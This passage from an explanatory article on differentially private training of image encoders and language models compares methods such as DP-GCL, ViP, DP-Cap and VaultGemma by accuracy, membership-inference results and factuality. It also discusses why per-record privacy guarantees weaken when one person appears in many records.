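The table shows results at $\varepsilon=10$. The first three columns give the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder's embeddings. The last shows how often the top ten results for a photograph of a pedestrian included the correct description.

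| Training | CIFAR-10 | Satellite images | Tissue images | Pedestrian search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on the private data | 30.6% | 50.5% | 69.7% | 15.5% |
| DP-SGD | 33.6% | 50.1% | 68.8% | 14.2% |
| Logit-DP | 32.1% | 51.4% | 65.7% | 16.4% |
| DP-CLIP | 35.1% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 18.5% |
| DP-GCL | 42.3% | 59.1% | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| Not private | 60.3% | 88.4% | 83.6% | 87.9% |

The three older methods hardly improved on an encoder that had never seen the private data, and sometimes did worse. DP-GCL was clearly better but still far behind non-private training, especially on satellite images. Its best result, on pedestrian search, came from fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP, so the privacy guarantee for that result does not cover CLIP's original training images.

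Li and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on encoders trained with DP-GCL on four sets of captioned images. The attacker had the weights and used the loss on each record to guess whether it was in the training data. With the threshold set to flag 1% of non-members, the attack found between 10.4% and 65.2% of members when training was not private, and at most 2.6% at $\varepsilon=10$. The formal guarantee is too weak to explain such strong protection, because an $\varepsilon$ of 10 lets the probability of an outcome grow by a factor of about 22,000. The attack was basic, and a stronger one might find more members.

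### Training tasks that treat each example separately

Developers can avoid the coupling altogether by choosing a different self-supervised task. In masked reconstruction, an encoder $\psi$ sees an image with most of its area hidden, and a second network $g$ tries to restore the whole picture:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert g(\psi(\mathrm{mask}(x_i)))-x_i\big\rVert^2 .$$

Each loss term depends on one image, so DP-SGD works without changes. Removing the negatives is not always enough, however. Standard BYOL, for example, uses batch normalisation, which mixes information from all the images in a batch.

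In *ViP*, Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) used masked reconstruction with 75% of each image hidden. Self-supervised training usually takes many passes through the data, and each pass weakens the privacy guarantee, so they first trained the model on about a million computer-generated textures, which contain no personal information. They then trained it with DP-SGD on 233 million captioned web images, ignoring the captions, with a guarantee of $\varepsilon=8$ for each image.

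A linear classifier on ViP's embeddings reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.5% for a non-private SimCLR encoder, which had the advantage of being trained on ImageNet. Among the other large datasets, Yu and colleagues report a higher score for ViP only on photographs of species, at 38.1% against 34.8%. ViP was slightly behind on two sets of scenes, although they write that it beat SimCLR on all of these datasets.

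The textures alone gave 49.8% on ImageNet, so the 233 million private images added only about six points. This gain depended on the size of the dataset, because with more images each one enters a smaller share of the batches, and the same $\varepsilon$ needs less noise. Training on 2 million images needed a noise multiplier of 2.50 and reached 52.6%, while 233 million images needed only 0.48. Batch size mattered even more. With batches of 8,192 instead of 98,304, private training lowered accuracy to 43.9%, below the result from textures alone.

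Captions can give the encoder a more informative task. Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, trained a model called DP-Cap to caption images. Unlike CLIP's loss, the captioning loss for each image depends only on that image and its caption. Trained on 233 million images at $\varepsilon=8$, DP-Cap reached 65.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.5% for the best earlier private encoder. This is close to the SimCLR result, although SimCLR used far fewer images and no captions.

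Next-word prediction also treats each piece of text separately. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning can create a "false sense of security", since the pretraining data remain exposed. Google trained the model on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. VaultGemma's guarantee is an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

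Google acknowledges that the model is less capable than non-private ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the difference with FactScore, the share of claims in a model's text that a reference source supports:

| Topic | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
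| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma was about as accurate on science as GPT-2, a model from 2019. VaultGemma used data from an older generation of models than Gemma 3, so privacy noise may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3.

### When one person appears in many records

The guarantees for DP-GCL, ViP, DP-Cap and VaultGemma apply to single records, so $\varepsilon$ adds up over one person's records, and $\delta$ grows as well. The combined $\varepsilon$ is up to 24 for someone with three photographs in ViP's training data, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 26 billion. It is up to 10 for someone whose address appears in five of VaultGemma's sequences, even though the guarantee for each sequence is fairly strong.

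The same photograph may appear on many websites, and one long document can be split across several training sequences. Removing exact copies helps, but it leaves different photographs of the same person and different pages with the same phone number. Google could protect each keyboard user's data as a whole because each phone's data arrived as one update. Scraped images and text usually have no reliable label showing whom they are about, so a developer cannot easily group them by person.

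The déjà vu test can also miss a privacy leak when one person appears in many photographs. Suppose someone has posted twenty photographs of themselves in the same café, and a random split puts ten in set A and ten in set B. Both encoders may learn to connect the café with that person's face. The test would then count the connection as correlation, although it reveals something private about one individual.

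Hospitals are in a better position because they know which scans belong to which patient. With masked reconstruction or captioning, a hospital could combine each patient's gradients before clipping, which would protect all of that patient's scans together. With DP-GCL, it would also have to stop one patient's scans from influencing several groups. Because there are fewer patients than scans, protecting patients at the same $\varepsilon$ would usually require more noise.
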